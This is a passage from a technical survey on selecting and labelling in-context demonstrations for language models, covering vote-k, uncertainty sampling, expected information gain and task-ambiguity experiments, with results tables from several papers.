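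The other assumptions are strong as well. Outputs are sums without noise, the pool contains every possible demonstration of the given kind, and the prompt has exactly two demonstrations. The shortest-solution assumption comes from experiments with transformers trained specifically on linear regression. A language model that already knows how to read a passage or do arithmetic doesn't have to estimate those skills from scratch. The theorems therefore fit GeoQuery, with its unfamiliar query language, better than SQuAD, where the mixed rule they support didn't help.

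### When the pool comes from another source

Xiao and colleagues' other main claim is that diverse selection holds up better when the demonstrations and the queries come from different sources. They tested this by answering queries from one dataset with four demonstrations from another. The table rows that list the same dataset twice are for comparison.

| Queries | Pool | Llama-3.1-8B, nearest | Llama-3.1-8B, mixed | Gemma-2-9B, nearest | Gemma-2-9B, mixed |
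|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 93.9 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 93.4 |
| SST-2 | IMDB film reviews | 90.8 | 90.8 | 89.9 | 91.1 |
| SST-2 | Amazon product reviews | 89.5 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 89.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | CommonsenseQA | 72.4 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | ARC-Easy | 66.7 | 67.7 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| SciQ | SciQ | 72.8 | 73.6 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| SciQ | SQuAD | 71.4 | 71.6 | 73.6 | 73.5 |

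When the pool came from another source, the mixed rule led by an average of 0.4 points. Only two of the eight gaps reached one point, and one was slightly negative. Each test had 1,000 questions, so 0.1 points is one answer.

On SST-2, nearest neighbours lost their lead when the source changed. They probably help less when even the closest examples in the pool are about a different kind of product. But not every diverse method is robust to such a change. When the pool changed from SST-2 to Amazon reviews, Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.4 points with nearest neighbours, 2.8 with the mixed rule, and 5.2 with the varied subset.

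A test on mathematics gives somewhat better support. Xiao and colleagues used 500 problems from a dataset called PRM800K as queries, and took demonstrations either from PRM800K or from GSM8K. The averages below cover four models from the Llama and Gemma families, each with four and with eight demonstrations. (The averages printed in the paper are a third too high, because they divide the sum of eight results by six.)

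| Pool | Random | Nearest | Varied subset | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 46.4 | 48.7 | 46.7 | 48.7 |
| GSM8K | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 47.3 |

With the GSM8K pool, the varied subset beat nearest neighbours by 0.9 points, after trailing by about two. The mixed rule, which did best in the sentiment tests, had no advantage here. Different diverse methods therefore win on different tests, and many of the margins are small enough that they could be due to chance. GeoQuery is again an exception, because the mixed rule's relative advantage grew when the queries required new combinations or longer programs.

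Later researchers have made the claim more strongly. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues with showing that diversity is crucial for performance and robustness on complex tasks. *Legal2LogicICL* (2026), which turns legal cases into logical formulas, combines relevance with diversity because overly similar cases might push the model towards patterns tied to particular people or things. This concern is sensible, but the results on changed sources are weak evidence for it because two collections of reviews can share the same misleading cues. A selector may do well on both without making the model any less dependent on those cues.

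*On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning* (2025) instead supports choosing similar demonstrations. It compares five random demonstrations with the five most similar to the query by its own similarity measure. The similar ones raised accuracy for Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, and the paper suggests that they help most on difficult tasks prone to spurious correlations. But higher accuracy on such a task doesn't show that the model relied less on the spurious feature, and a comparison with random examples doesn't show whether a varied set would have done better still.

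## Choosing which examples to have labelled

The selectors described so far need a labelled pool. When only the inputs exist, the developer must first choose which ones to label, a task called selective annotation. It is a form of active learning, which researchers studied long before language models could learn from a prompt. In pool-based active learning, a selector starts with unlabelled inputs and a budget of B labels. It picks one input or a small batch, a person labels it, and the developer retrains the model on everything labelled so far. These steps repeat until the budget runs out.

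Uncertainty sampling spends the budget on the inputs that the current model finds hardest to classify. The simplest measure is

u(x) = 1 − P(ŷ | x),

where ŷ is the label the model considers most probable. With four possible labels, as *LLM on a Budget* (2025) points out, a model is most uncertain when it gives each a probability of 0.25, which makes u(x) 0.75. Other common measures are the gap between the two most probable labels and the entropy, −Σ p log p over all the labels. Diversity-based rules instead favour inputs that differ from those already labelled, according to the survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025).

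Prompting removes the retraining step and leaves the weights unchanged, so a new label has an effect only when its example appears in a prompt. Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, therefore choose all their examples in one round, arguing that more rounds make no sense if the model isn't updated. But a model's predictions do change as examples are added to its prompt, so several of the selectors below work in rounds, putting the examples labelled so far into the prompt before choosing more.

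Labelling budgets are small, often between 16 and 100 labels. If all the labelled examples fit in the prompt, every query can get the same ones. Otherwise a second selector, usually nearest-neighbour retrieval, picks a few of them for each query. A label is wasted if this selector never picks its example.

### Vote-k

Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, designed a method called vote-k with this second step in mind. For a budget of M labels, it works as follows:

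1. Embed every unlabelled input, and draw an arrow from each one to its 150 nearest neighbours.
2. Treat each arrow as a vote. The score of an input u is the sum of s(v) over all unlabelled inputs v with an arrow to u, where s(v) = 10⁻ᶜ and c is the number of v's neighbours already chosen.
3. Choose the input with the highest score, update the votes, and repeat until a tenth of the budget is spent.
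4. Put these examples in the prompt with their labels, and have the model predict an output for every remaining input. The average log probability of the output's tokens serves as the model's confidence.
5. Sort the remaining inputs by confidence into M equal buckets. Discard the most confident tenth of the buckets, and take the input with the highest vote score from each of the others. (The paper's pseudocode uses ten larger buckets instead.)

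An input with many votes is a near neighbour of many others, so retrieval is likely to return it often. A vote counts as 1 at first, 0.1 once one of the voter's neighbours has been chosen, and 0.01 once two have, so later choices tend to come from other parts of the pool. Discarding the buckets where the model is most confident avoids labelling inputs whose labels it can probably predict.

Votes don't measure whether labelling an example would rule out a wrong reading of the task, as the six-review pool shows. Suppose the labels are hidden, similarity means word overlap, and each review votes only for its nearest neighbour. The reviews then form three pairs that vote for each other: A and E (the films), B and F ("superb"), and C and D (the soups). With a budget of three, voting alone picks one review from each pair. If ties go to the earlier review, it picks A, B and C, which fit both "positive"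 and "about a film". Labelling E instead of A would have ruled out "about a film", but A and E have equal scores. The next section covers selectors designed to find such examples.

Su and colleagues tested vote-k on ten datasets, mostly with GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, and on three of them with Codex. On average, vote-k beat random choice by 5.2 points with 100 labelled examples and by 5.8 with 18. On six datasets, 18 examples chosen by vote-k worked better than 100 chosen at random. The table compares several rules on three of the datasets, with 100 labelled examples each.

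| Rule for choosing what to label | HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | SST-5 (sentiment, five labels) | MWoZ (tracking a dialogue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.2 | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| Least confident | 68.4 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| Most diverse | 68.2 | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| Votes only | 69.5 | 51.9 | 50.2 |
| Full vote-k | 70.7 | 53.0 | 51.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the votes. The confidence stage adds just over a point, and leaving it out makes selection more than ten times faster. Choosing the inputs the model was least confident about also beat random choice by two to three points on all three datasets.

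When Su and colleagues drew demonstrations at random from the 100 labelled examples instead of retrieving similar ones, vote-k's advantage disappeared. On MWoZ it scored 35.6%, compared with 43.8% for random labelling. They conclude that vote-k needs similarity-based retrieval. However, vote-k still helped when they labelled only 18 examples and put all of them in the prompt, with no retrieval. Perhaps the chosen set works well as a whole or as a pool for retrieval, but a random sample from it loses the balance that the votes created.

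The examples chosen for labelling didn't help with fine-tuning at first. RoBERTa scored 53.5% on HellaSwag when fine-tuned on 100 examples chosen by vote-k, and 55.6% with random ones. After the researchers removed the most unusual tenth of the pool, it scored 59.6% with vote-k's examples and 56.8% with random ones. Retrieval may protect a prompt from unusual examples by rarely returning them, whereas fine-tuning uses every example.

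Vote-k's advantage was already smaller with larger models. On HellaSwag it gained 7.5 points with GPT-Neo and 2.6 with GPT-3. In a recent test, it has almost none. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Verb-ICL*, compared labelling rules on six tasks, such as finding disease names in text and turning requests into formal queries. With GPT-4o-mini and the same retriever for each rule, the average scores were:

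| Rule | 16 labels | 64 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.7 | 50.7 |
| Vote-k | 39.8 | 50.6 |
| One example from each cluster | 42.1 | 51.7 |
| Covering the pool's tokens | 45.0 | 53.6 |

The last rule adapts Set-BSR, the token-coverage method from the previous section, by treating the whole pool as one long query. Bai and colleagues argue that whole-sentence embeddings, which vote-k uses, miss the local patterns that matter for these tasks. They report that the methods rank in the same order for GPT-5.4-mini on two of the datasets.

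They also tried to get more out of each label. If the model answered a labelled example wrongly when given the others as demonstrations, GPT-4.1 wrote a note explaining the error, and they added the note to the prompt next to that example. This added 1.6 points with 16 labels and 2.4 with 64.

### Learning to choose one example at a time

Instead of designing a rule by hand, Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, trained one by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions lead to good results. They describe building a prompt as a series of decisions:

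- **State:** the labelled examples already in the prompt.
- **Action:** choosing the next input to label, or stopping.
- **Reward:** the change in the model's accuracy on 100 labelled test items when the new example joins the prompt.

If f(s) is the accuracy with prompt s, the reward for adding example a is f(s + a) − f(s). The rewards for a whole prompt add up to the final accuracy minus the accuracy with no demonstrations, because the intermediate terms cancel. The program can therefore learn from every step while still optimizing the final prompt.

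It learns a function Q(s, a), the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. This function satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a) + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the state that follows. A small neural network estimates Q from 2,000 randomly built prompts. Its inputs are the number of examples chosen so far, the language model's predicted probabilities for the candidate's label, and the entropy of those probabilities. The network doesn't receive the candidate's text, which makes it easier to use on a new task.

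The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 (the 345-million-parameter version) with four demonstrations, averaged over two sentiment datasets, a news-topic dataset and a question-type dataset.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest entropy | 59.3% |
| Random | 59.6% |
| Random examples in a better order | 63.5% |
| Learned policy, new task | 65.4% |
| Learned policy, same task but new examples | 71.6% |
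| Best of ten random sets | 72.5% |
| Adding the best example at each step, using labels | 78.0% |

The learned policy beat random choice by 12 points on a task it had trained on, but that training used 200 labelled examples from the task. When a labelled test set was available, drawing ten random prompts and keeping the best one was far simpler and worked slightly better.

The new-task result is more relevant to someone with no labels. The policy trained on three datasets, then chose examples from 1,000 unlabelled inputs in the fourth. On average it beat random choice by 5.8 points and reordering by only 1.9, but on SST-2 it was 4.3 points worse than random choice. With five runs per dataset, some of these figures are uncertain by around ten points either way.

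Zhang and colleagues also used the GPT-2 policy to choose demonstrations for three larger GPT-3 models. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for Ada, fell by 1.6 for Babbage, and rose by 1.8 for Curie, which they ran only once. After they corrected the models' bias towards certain labels, accuracy rose by 0.4 points for Ada, stayed the same for Babbage, and fell by 0.9 for Curie. A policy may partly learn the quirks of one model. For example, on product reviews, GPT-2 averaged 87.8% with four positive demonstrations and 83.3% with two positive and two negative, although a person would probably choose the balanced set.

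### Similarity, diversity and uncertainty compared

Margatina and colleagues ran a much broader comparison. They tested 15 models from the GPT and OPT families, with up to 30 billion parameters, on 15 classification and nine multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, chosen in one of four ways:

- **Random** choice from the pool.
- **Diversity**, which sorts the pool into 16 clusters and takes one example from each.
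- **Similarity**, which retrieves the 16 nearest neighbours of each test item, as KATE does.
- **Uncertainty**, which takes the inputs with the highest perplexity.

Similarity did best, diversity usually came second, and uncertainty came last. On classification tasks, the smallest GPT-2 with similar demonstrations averaged higher than the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX with random ones. On multiple-choice tasks, the three methods other than similarity scored close to one another. On most datasets, similar demonstrations were much less useful when their labels were random, as a later section discusses.

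This ranking is weak evidence about how to spend a labelling budget, partly because of how Margatina and colleagues measured uncertainty. The perplexity of an input with T tokens is

exp[−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)],

which is high when the model finds the wording surprising. It doesn't involve the label at all. "dat soup slapped fr" is surprising text with an obvious sentiment, while "The film was about what I expected" is ordinary text with a doubtful one. Margatina and colleagues used perplexity because an off-the-shelf language model has no classification layer to supply label probabilities. But Zhang and colleagues got such probabilities by comparing the model's predictions for the label words. High perplexity is also an unpromising thing to look for, since Gonen and colleagues had found in 2022 that prompts with low perplexity tend to work better.

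Similarity also had far more labels to draw on. The other rules need 16 labels in total, but retrieving 16 neighbours for each of 1,000 test items could require up to 16,000. Margatina and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. Their result supports retrieving similar examples from a pool that already has labels, but gives little evidence about which 16 inputs to label.

The ranking of the methods even depended on the scoring metric. On classification with three of the models, similarity ranked first by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, but diversity ranked first by accuracy.

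They also compared the most and least uncertain examples. The smaller GPT-2 models did better with the least uncertain examples, while larger models, most clearly GPT-NeoX, began to benefit from the most uncertain. Margatina and colleagues suggest that still larger models might gain more, but this is speculative because the evidence comes mainly from one model and uncertainty is still measured by perplexity.

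### Measuring doubt about the label

Choosing examples by how uncertain the model is about their labels has had mixed results. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the inputs the model was least confident about worked better than random ones, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, choosing by entropy made no difference. One weakness of pure uncertainty sampling is that the hardest inputs may be unusual or resemble one another.

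Mavromatis, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Which Examples to Annotate for In-Context Learning?*, therefore combined uncertainty with coverage in a method called AdaICL. It treats the half of the pool with the least confident predictions as hard, and links each hard input to similar ones. It then repeatedly selects an input to be labelled, choosing the one whose neighbourhood contains the largest number of hard inputs not yet covered. If it covers them all before the budget runs out, it adds the new examples to the prompt and measures the model's confidence again.

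With 20 labels and five retrieved demonstrations, AdaICL beat the best competing method on classification by 1.9 points with GPT-J and 3.2 with a small GPT-Neo. The other methods included vote-k and choosing the inputs with the least confident predictions. On topic and sentiment tasks, AdaICL needed about a third as many labels as random choice to reach the same accuracy.

Krasheninnikov, Afolabi and colleagues, in *Beyond Grey-Box Assumptions*, repeated this kind of test on newer models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, using CoverICL, a later version of AdaICL. Many commercial services return only text, without probabilities, so they also tried estimating uncertainty from disagreement. They asked the model the same question five times and computed

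(number of different answers − 1) / 4.

The table shows average accuracy on five datasets. The two columns use different versions of the models, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Rule | Uncertainty from probabilities | Uncertainty from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.75% | 68.16% |
| Most uncertain | 59.94% | 68.71% |
| Vote-k | 60.21% | 67.83% |
| CoverICL | 62.34% | 68.45% |

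CoverICL's lead in the first column depends heavily on the smallest Qwen3 model, on which it beat random choice by 11 points. Without that model, its average lead falls from 2.6 points to 1.1. For the two models with at least 8 billion parameters, all the methods were within two points of one another.

The disagreement measure is also too crude for a task with two labels. Five answers can contain at most two different labels, so the score is either 0 or 0.25. A model that answers "positive" four times out of five gets the same score as one that does so three times out of five. Counting how often the most common answer appears would distinguish these cases, so a better measure might still work despite the small gains in the second column.

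Uncertainty may also be more useful after the first few labels. Frey (2026), in *When, Where, How*, studied this with tabular models, which predict a table row's label from labelled rows supplied as context, without any change to their weights. The study acquired up to 100 labels in batches of ten on 20 datasets. A mixed rule, which spreads its choices over the more uncertain half of the pool, performed best for the first 40 labels. Rules aimed at improving predictions on the test rows overtook it after 50 to 60 labels. With very little context, the model's predictions carry little information, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to which examples to label.

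In Frey's summary, diversity is best early on. But the winning rule also used uncertainty, and a rule based only on spreading out the labels did worse than random choice on average over the whole process.

One of the rules that did well later offers a way to use similarity within the budget. It finds the test rows on which the model is least certain, then selects the nearest pool row to each for labelling. Even choosing the test rows at random and labelling their nearest pool rows was slightly better than labelling pool rows at random. Both rules need the test inputs in advance, though not their labels. They may not carry over directly to language models, which have often learned a good deal about a task before seeing any demonstrations, so their uncertainty might be informative from the start.

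### Using the model's internal activity

A model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model reads a prompt, might show which examples are useful without anyone having to test them. Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) tried this with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*. They ran the model on every pairing of about 1,000 candidate demonstrations with the test questions. To score each candidate, they reduced each layer's activations to a single number, such as the variance or the largest value, and averaged it over layers and questions. They also tried four settings for which parts of the prompt the model could use when processing each token.

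The scores predicted poorly how well a candidate worked. The rank correlation between score and accuracy never exceeded about 0.33 in absolute value, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. On a set of science questions, the candidates with the highest, middle and lowest scores never included the best one. On school mathematics, one measure gave every candidate the same score.

A low p-value suggests that some correlation exists, but Osman and colleagues interpret the low p-values in several tests as strong evidence that there is none. The results fit better with a correlation too weak to be useful for selection. The experiment also can't show whether activations could help match examples to particular queries, because the researchers averaged each score over all the test questions and used one demonstration per prompt.

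They suspect that the method failed because models store many overlapping features in the same numbers, and they suggest separating the features with sparse autoencoders. This may not be enough, since the particular features that Hao and colleagues' PULSE picked out with such autoencoders seemed to account for little of its improvement.

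## Choosing examples that separate one possible task from another

The selectors in the previous section choose inputs to label that are typical, varied or hard for the model, but those labels may not show which task the user means. In the review pool, voting picked A, B and C, which fit "positive" and "about a film" equally well. A more direct approach is to list the rules the user might mean and pick the example whose label should narrow the list most.

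### Expected information gain

After someone has labelled the examples x₁ to xₙ, the candidate rules still in play are

R = {r : r(xᵢ) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n}.

Give each remaining rule a probability p(r). The entropy

H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for a single rule, 1 for two equally likely rules and 2 for four. The selector doesn't know an example's label in advance, so it averages over the possible labels:

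EIG(x) = H(R) − Σ p(y | x) H(R | x, y).

The sum runs over the labels y. H(R | x, y) is the entropy that would remain if x turned out to have label y, and p(y | x) is the total probability of the rules that give x that label. This quantity is the expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1956 proposal by Lindley.

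Suppose the prompt already contains C ("The soup was cold", 0) and A ("A wonderful film", 1), the pair that the diversity and coverage selectors chose. The table shows what each candidate rule predicts for the other four reviews. The "soup" rule predicts 0 if the word *soup* appears and 1 otherwise.

| | Review | "Positive" | "About a film" | "Soup" | Gain, first two rules | Gain, all three rules |
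|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | The acting was superb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| D | The soup was salty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| E | A dull film | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| F | The pasta was superb | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |

The first two rules are equally likely, so the entropy starts at 1 bit. Learning the label of B or D changes nothing, because both rules predict the same label for each of those examples. The rules predict different labels for E and for F, so learning the label of either one leaves a single rule and reduces the entropy to 0.

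With all three rules still possible, the entropy starts at log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. E and F each separate one rule from the other two, so their expected gains are equal, but their actual gains may differ. If the user means "positive", E has the label 0, which rules out the other two rules. F has the label 1, which also fits the soup rule, so the selector would then pick E to decide between the remaining two. Selection by similarity and selection by coverage both left E out.

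The most informative label splits the candidates evenly. With eight equally likely rules, a label that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single rule from the other seven provides 0.54 bits on average. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that taking the largest gain at every step isn't always the best plan, because a step that reveals little can make a more informative one possible later.

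A demonstration can also help identify the rule without helping to answer the query. If the query were "A superb film", all three rules would give 1, so a label for E would identify the rule but not change the answer. This limitation matters less when one fixed set of demonstrations is used for many different queries.

### Missing rules and wrong labels

The calculation covers only the rules on the list. Suppose a user wants to separate soup reviews from all others, but the list contains only "positive" and "about a film". If the selector queries F, the label is 1, which removes "about a film" and leaves "positive" with probability 1. The entropy is then zero, so every other example has an expected gain of zero and the selector stops. E's label would have ruled out "positive" as well. Querying E first is no better, because it leaves "about a film", which is also wrong.

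An entropy of zero therefore means only that one listed rule is left. Labeling a few more randomly chosen examples would be an easy way to check that rule, since a badly wrong rule should soon fail on some of them.

A wrong label can do the same damage. If the user means "positive" but an annotator mistakenly gives E the label 1, the selector discards the intended rule and never asks about F. It can guard against this by lowering a rule's probability instead of deleting it. An equivalent form of the expected gain helps here:

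EIG(x) = H(Y | x) − Σ p(r) H(Y | x, r).

The first term is the uncertainty about the label, and the second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the selector knew the rule. If labels are wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits, so a label for E provides 0.53 bits instead of 1. That label makes the odds between "positive" and "about a film" 9 to 1. A label for F would then provide another 0.21 bits, and if it supports the same rule, the odds rise to 81 to 1.

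*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar soft update for conversations. After a user replies to a clarifying question, a language model rates from 0 to 10 how consistent each candidate meaning is with the reply, and the ratings become weights.

The second form of the equation also shows where uncertainty sampling can go wrong. The review "Dinner and a film, about what I expected" has unclear sentiment and may or may not count as a film review. If each rule gives it a 50% chance of either label, the label is as uncertain as it can be, so uncertainty sampling would rank the review first. But knowing the label wouldn't help determine which rule is right, so expected information gain would rank it last.

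### How people and models handle ambiguous tasks

Finding a disambiguating example helps only if the model makes use of it. Si and colleagues' tests, described earlier, had mixed results on this point. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built a simpler test called AmbiBench. It consists of sentences with two features, either of which could determine whether the label is X or Y. The features come in three pairs:

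- whether the subject is a human or an animal, and whether the location is indoors or outdoors
- whether a leader is religious or secular, and whether the pronoun is "he" or "she"
- whether the sentence contains a proper noun, and whether it contains a negation

The first experiment measured the effect of instructions, which either named the relevant feature or left it out. Each prompt had two demonstrations whose labels fitted either feature, such as "The hawk is in the canyon" labelled X and "The director is in the museum" labelled Y. The two features implied different labels for the next sentence, such as "The hiker is in the meadow", because the hiker is human like the director but outdoors like the hawk.

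When the feature wasn't named, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as they should. But people scored 100% on negation, apparently because they assumed it was the relevant feature. When the feature was named, people scored 100% on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both trained on human feedback, came close. The other models did relatively poorly, including GPT-3 davinci, which lacked that training, and smaller models that had it. The two conditions had 51 and 33 human participants, so fewer than ten people did each task in each condition.

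In the second experiment, the instruction always left out the feature, and people and models labelled 20 random sentences and saw the correct answer after each one. Tamkin and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner that guesses until the examples determine the task and makes no mistakes afterwards. After the first sentence, each new one has a 50% chance of separating the two features, so the chance that the task is still ambiguous after five sentences is only about 6%.

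The best model, text-davinci-002, was more accurate than the human participants, who did about as well as two models without feedback training. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling this performance superhuman, since participants may have been tired or distracted. Every model did considerably worse than the ideal learner. The prompts often contained enough information to identify the task before the models could use it reliably.

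A selector could save very little on AmbiBench. After the first sentence, random choice needs two more on average to separate the features, and a perfect selector needs one. A selector could save more when disambiguating examples are rare. In the set of 100 reviews from the first section, only two separate "positive" from "about a film", so finding one by random draws from a large pool with the same proportion would take 50 reviews on average.

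An appendix reports a test of a single added example in a more practical setting. The prompt asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create online storage for named users, and by chance both demonstrations had Japanese names and a server region in Japan. For users with non-Japanese names, the model sometimes chose a different region, much more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one demonstration that paired a non-Japanese name with the Japanese region made the model almost perfect on other names of the same national origin.

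This result is far better than Si and colleagues' result for final punctuation, where eight disambiguating examples barely affected the same model. The rules probably explain the difference, since using the same region every time is easy to infer, and Tamkin and colleagues deliberately left features such as full stops and capital letters out of AmbiBench.

Training can also improve how a model uses such examples. The researchers fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to surpass it over the first eight examples. Training on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement, so the gain came from the ambiguity.

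However, models that inferred a task well often couldn't name it. When the researchers asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 which category the instruction had withheld, the models sometimes correctly named the categories of religious leaders and proper nouns but did poorly on the other features. A selector that prompts a model of this kind to list the candidate rules could easily miss the intended one.

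*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) directly compares ambiguous examples, which fit several plausible rules, with identifying examples, which point more strongly to a single rule. It drew two, four or eight demonstrations at random from a pool of one kind or the other and tested models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters on two tasks. Identifying examples gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and their advantage generally grew with the number of demonstrations. This agrees with the prediction from Bayes' theorem described earlier. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) reports the same experiment, so the two papers provide only one piece of evidence.

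### Finding disambiguating examples through uncertainty

Listing the candidate rules is difficult for most real tasks, but a model's uncertainty can sometimes reveal which examples would separate them. If a model has learned two features that both predict the label, its confidence drops on an input where they disagree, because each feature supports a different label.

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* by fine-tuning pretrained models, so their results don't directly concern prompts. They used uncertainty sampling in the usual rounds of labelling and retraining.

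One of their datasets was the waterbird photographs described earlier. In the training images, 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background, so only one image in 20 could show that the bird mattered and not the background. In another dataset, Treeperson, the task was to tell whether a photograph contained a person. In the training set, 90% of the photographs with people also contained a building, and 90% of those without people contained a tree. On both datasets, uncertainty sampling picked the mismatched images much more often than random choice did, although nobody had told the model which images these were.

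The other two datasets tested changes in the source of the data. One contained photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, and the other contained Amazon reviews by new reviewers.

| Dataset | Accuracy gain over random choice | Labels random choice needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 points | 5 times as many |
| Wildlife cameras | 9 points | 1.8 times as many |
| Treeperson | 2 points | 1.6 times as many |
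| Amazon reviews | 1 point | 1.3 times as many |

The gain on Waterbirds came mainly from the mismatched images, where accuracy rose by 25 points. The only text dataset had the smallest gain, perhaps because new reviewers change the task less than new backgrounds do.

Uncertainty sampling helped only when the image models were pretrained. When they started from random weights, it was no better than random choice and sometimes worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a model that can't represent bird type and background separately won't be uncertain when the two disagree. A simple linear classifier could tell these features apart far more easily from the pretrained models' activations than from those of the models trained from random weights. *Plex* (2022) also found that active learning worked much better with pretrained image models, though on ordinary classification tasks.

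Uncertainty sampling needs a model that hasn't yet settled on one feature. A model that relies entirely on the background will confidently misclassify a waterbird on land, so the method won't select the image that could correct it. The same could happen with a language model that strongly favors one interpretation of its demonstrations.

Choosing uncertain inputs for prompts has brought small and inconsistent gains, as the previous section showed. Those experiments mostly used standard benchmarks, which may not have contained a strong rival rule that a label could rule out. They don't show how well the method would work on a prompt with a spurious cue that is right 95% of the time.

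### Asking the question that splits the candidates

A language model can also generate the candidates itself. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, developed a method for requests that allow several solutions. In one of their examples, the request is to remove all elements that occur more than once from a list of numbers. For the list 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, one reading gives 4, 3, 5 and another gives just 3. The method works as follows:

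1. Ask the model for N different solutions that fit everything the user has specified so far.
2. Ask it for M questions that might clarify the request.
3. Work out how each solution would answer each question.
4. Score each question by how evenly the answers divide the solutions.
5. Put the highest-scoring question to the user.
6. Add the answer to the request, discard solutions that conflict with it, and repeat.

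The score is −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of solutions that give answer k. This is the expected information gain if all the solutions are equally likely and each gives exactly one answer to each question. For programs, one kind of question is an input for which the user supplies the correct output. In the example above, the input 1, 2, 3 would score zero because both readings return it unchanged, but the two readings give different outputs for 4, 4, 3, 5, 5. The input and the user's answer become an input-output example in the prompt, so choosing the question means choosing which demonstration to have labelled.

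Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming problems, and APPS, a harder set based on programming competitions. They left out problems the models already solved almost every time. The table shows the percentage of correct programs after four questions. In a yes-or-no question, the user confirms or rejects a proposed test. "Model's own" means the model simply wrote a question, and "best split" means the method chose one of five questions.

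| | HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo | HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | APPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | APPS, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | about 46 | about 71 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Yes-or-no, model's own | 70.8 | 79.6 | 62.4 | 62.9 |
| Yes-or-no, best split | 85.6 | 81.5 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
| Input, model's own | 75.9 | 83.5 | 69.7 | 75.1 |
| Input, best split | 85.0 | 83.8 | 77.3 | 87.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking questions at all, but choosing them well adds 8 to 15 points in three of the four columns. This advantage was smaller with GPT-4o-mini than with GPT-3.5-turbo on HumanEval, where GPT-4o-mini has less room to improve, but larger on APPS. Kobalczyk and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage shrinks with more capable models therefore matches the results on HumanEval but not on APPS.

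These results probably overstate what the same examples would do in an ordinary prompt. The method runs every program it generates against the answers so far and throws away those that fail, so the model can't ignore an example. The simulated user was also a correct reference program, so it never gave a wrong answer. Some problems may have been hard rather than ambiguous, as Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge, in which case the examples helped in some other way.

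They also had models play Twenty Questions, limited to animals and ten questions. They scored each game from 0, if the correct animal was missing from the model's ten final guesses, to 10, if the model ranked it first. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the method averaged 6.2, compared with 5.1 when the model wrote five questions and picked the best itself, and 4.9 when it wrote just one. With GPT-4o-mini, the three averages were 6.8, 6.6 and 5.5, so the stronger model could choose among its own questions almost as well as the method did.

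The scores depend on the sampled solutions. If none of the 20 sampled animals resembles the correct one, the method can't favour questions that would lead towards it. This is the same problem as the missing rule. The prompt therefore asked for a diverse and representative list. This made the samples divide more evenly over a fixed set of 330 questions and raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten samples, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with 30.

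Samples can also be wrong. As requirements accumulated, GPT-3.5-turbo more often listed animals that broke some of them, so the researchers had the model check its own list and remove any that failed. Generated programs don't have this problem, because running them shows whether they meet the requirements.

Treating all solutions as equally likely worked better than weighting them by the model's probabilities. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the weighted version scored only 4.1, worse than asking one unselected question each time. The model's probabilities reflect what it tends to produce, which may differ from what a particular user wants. The same choice arises when selecting demonstrations. In Si and colleagues' test of sentiment against subject matter, text-davinci-002 followed sentiment on 92.4% of the reviews. Using this figure as the probability that the user means "positive" would reduce the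 expected gain from labelling E from 1 bit to 0.39, even though the model's tendency is little evidence of what this user means.

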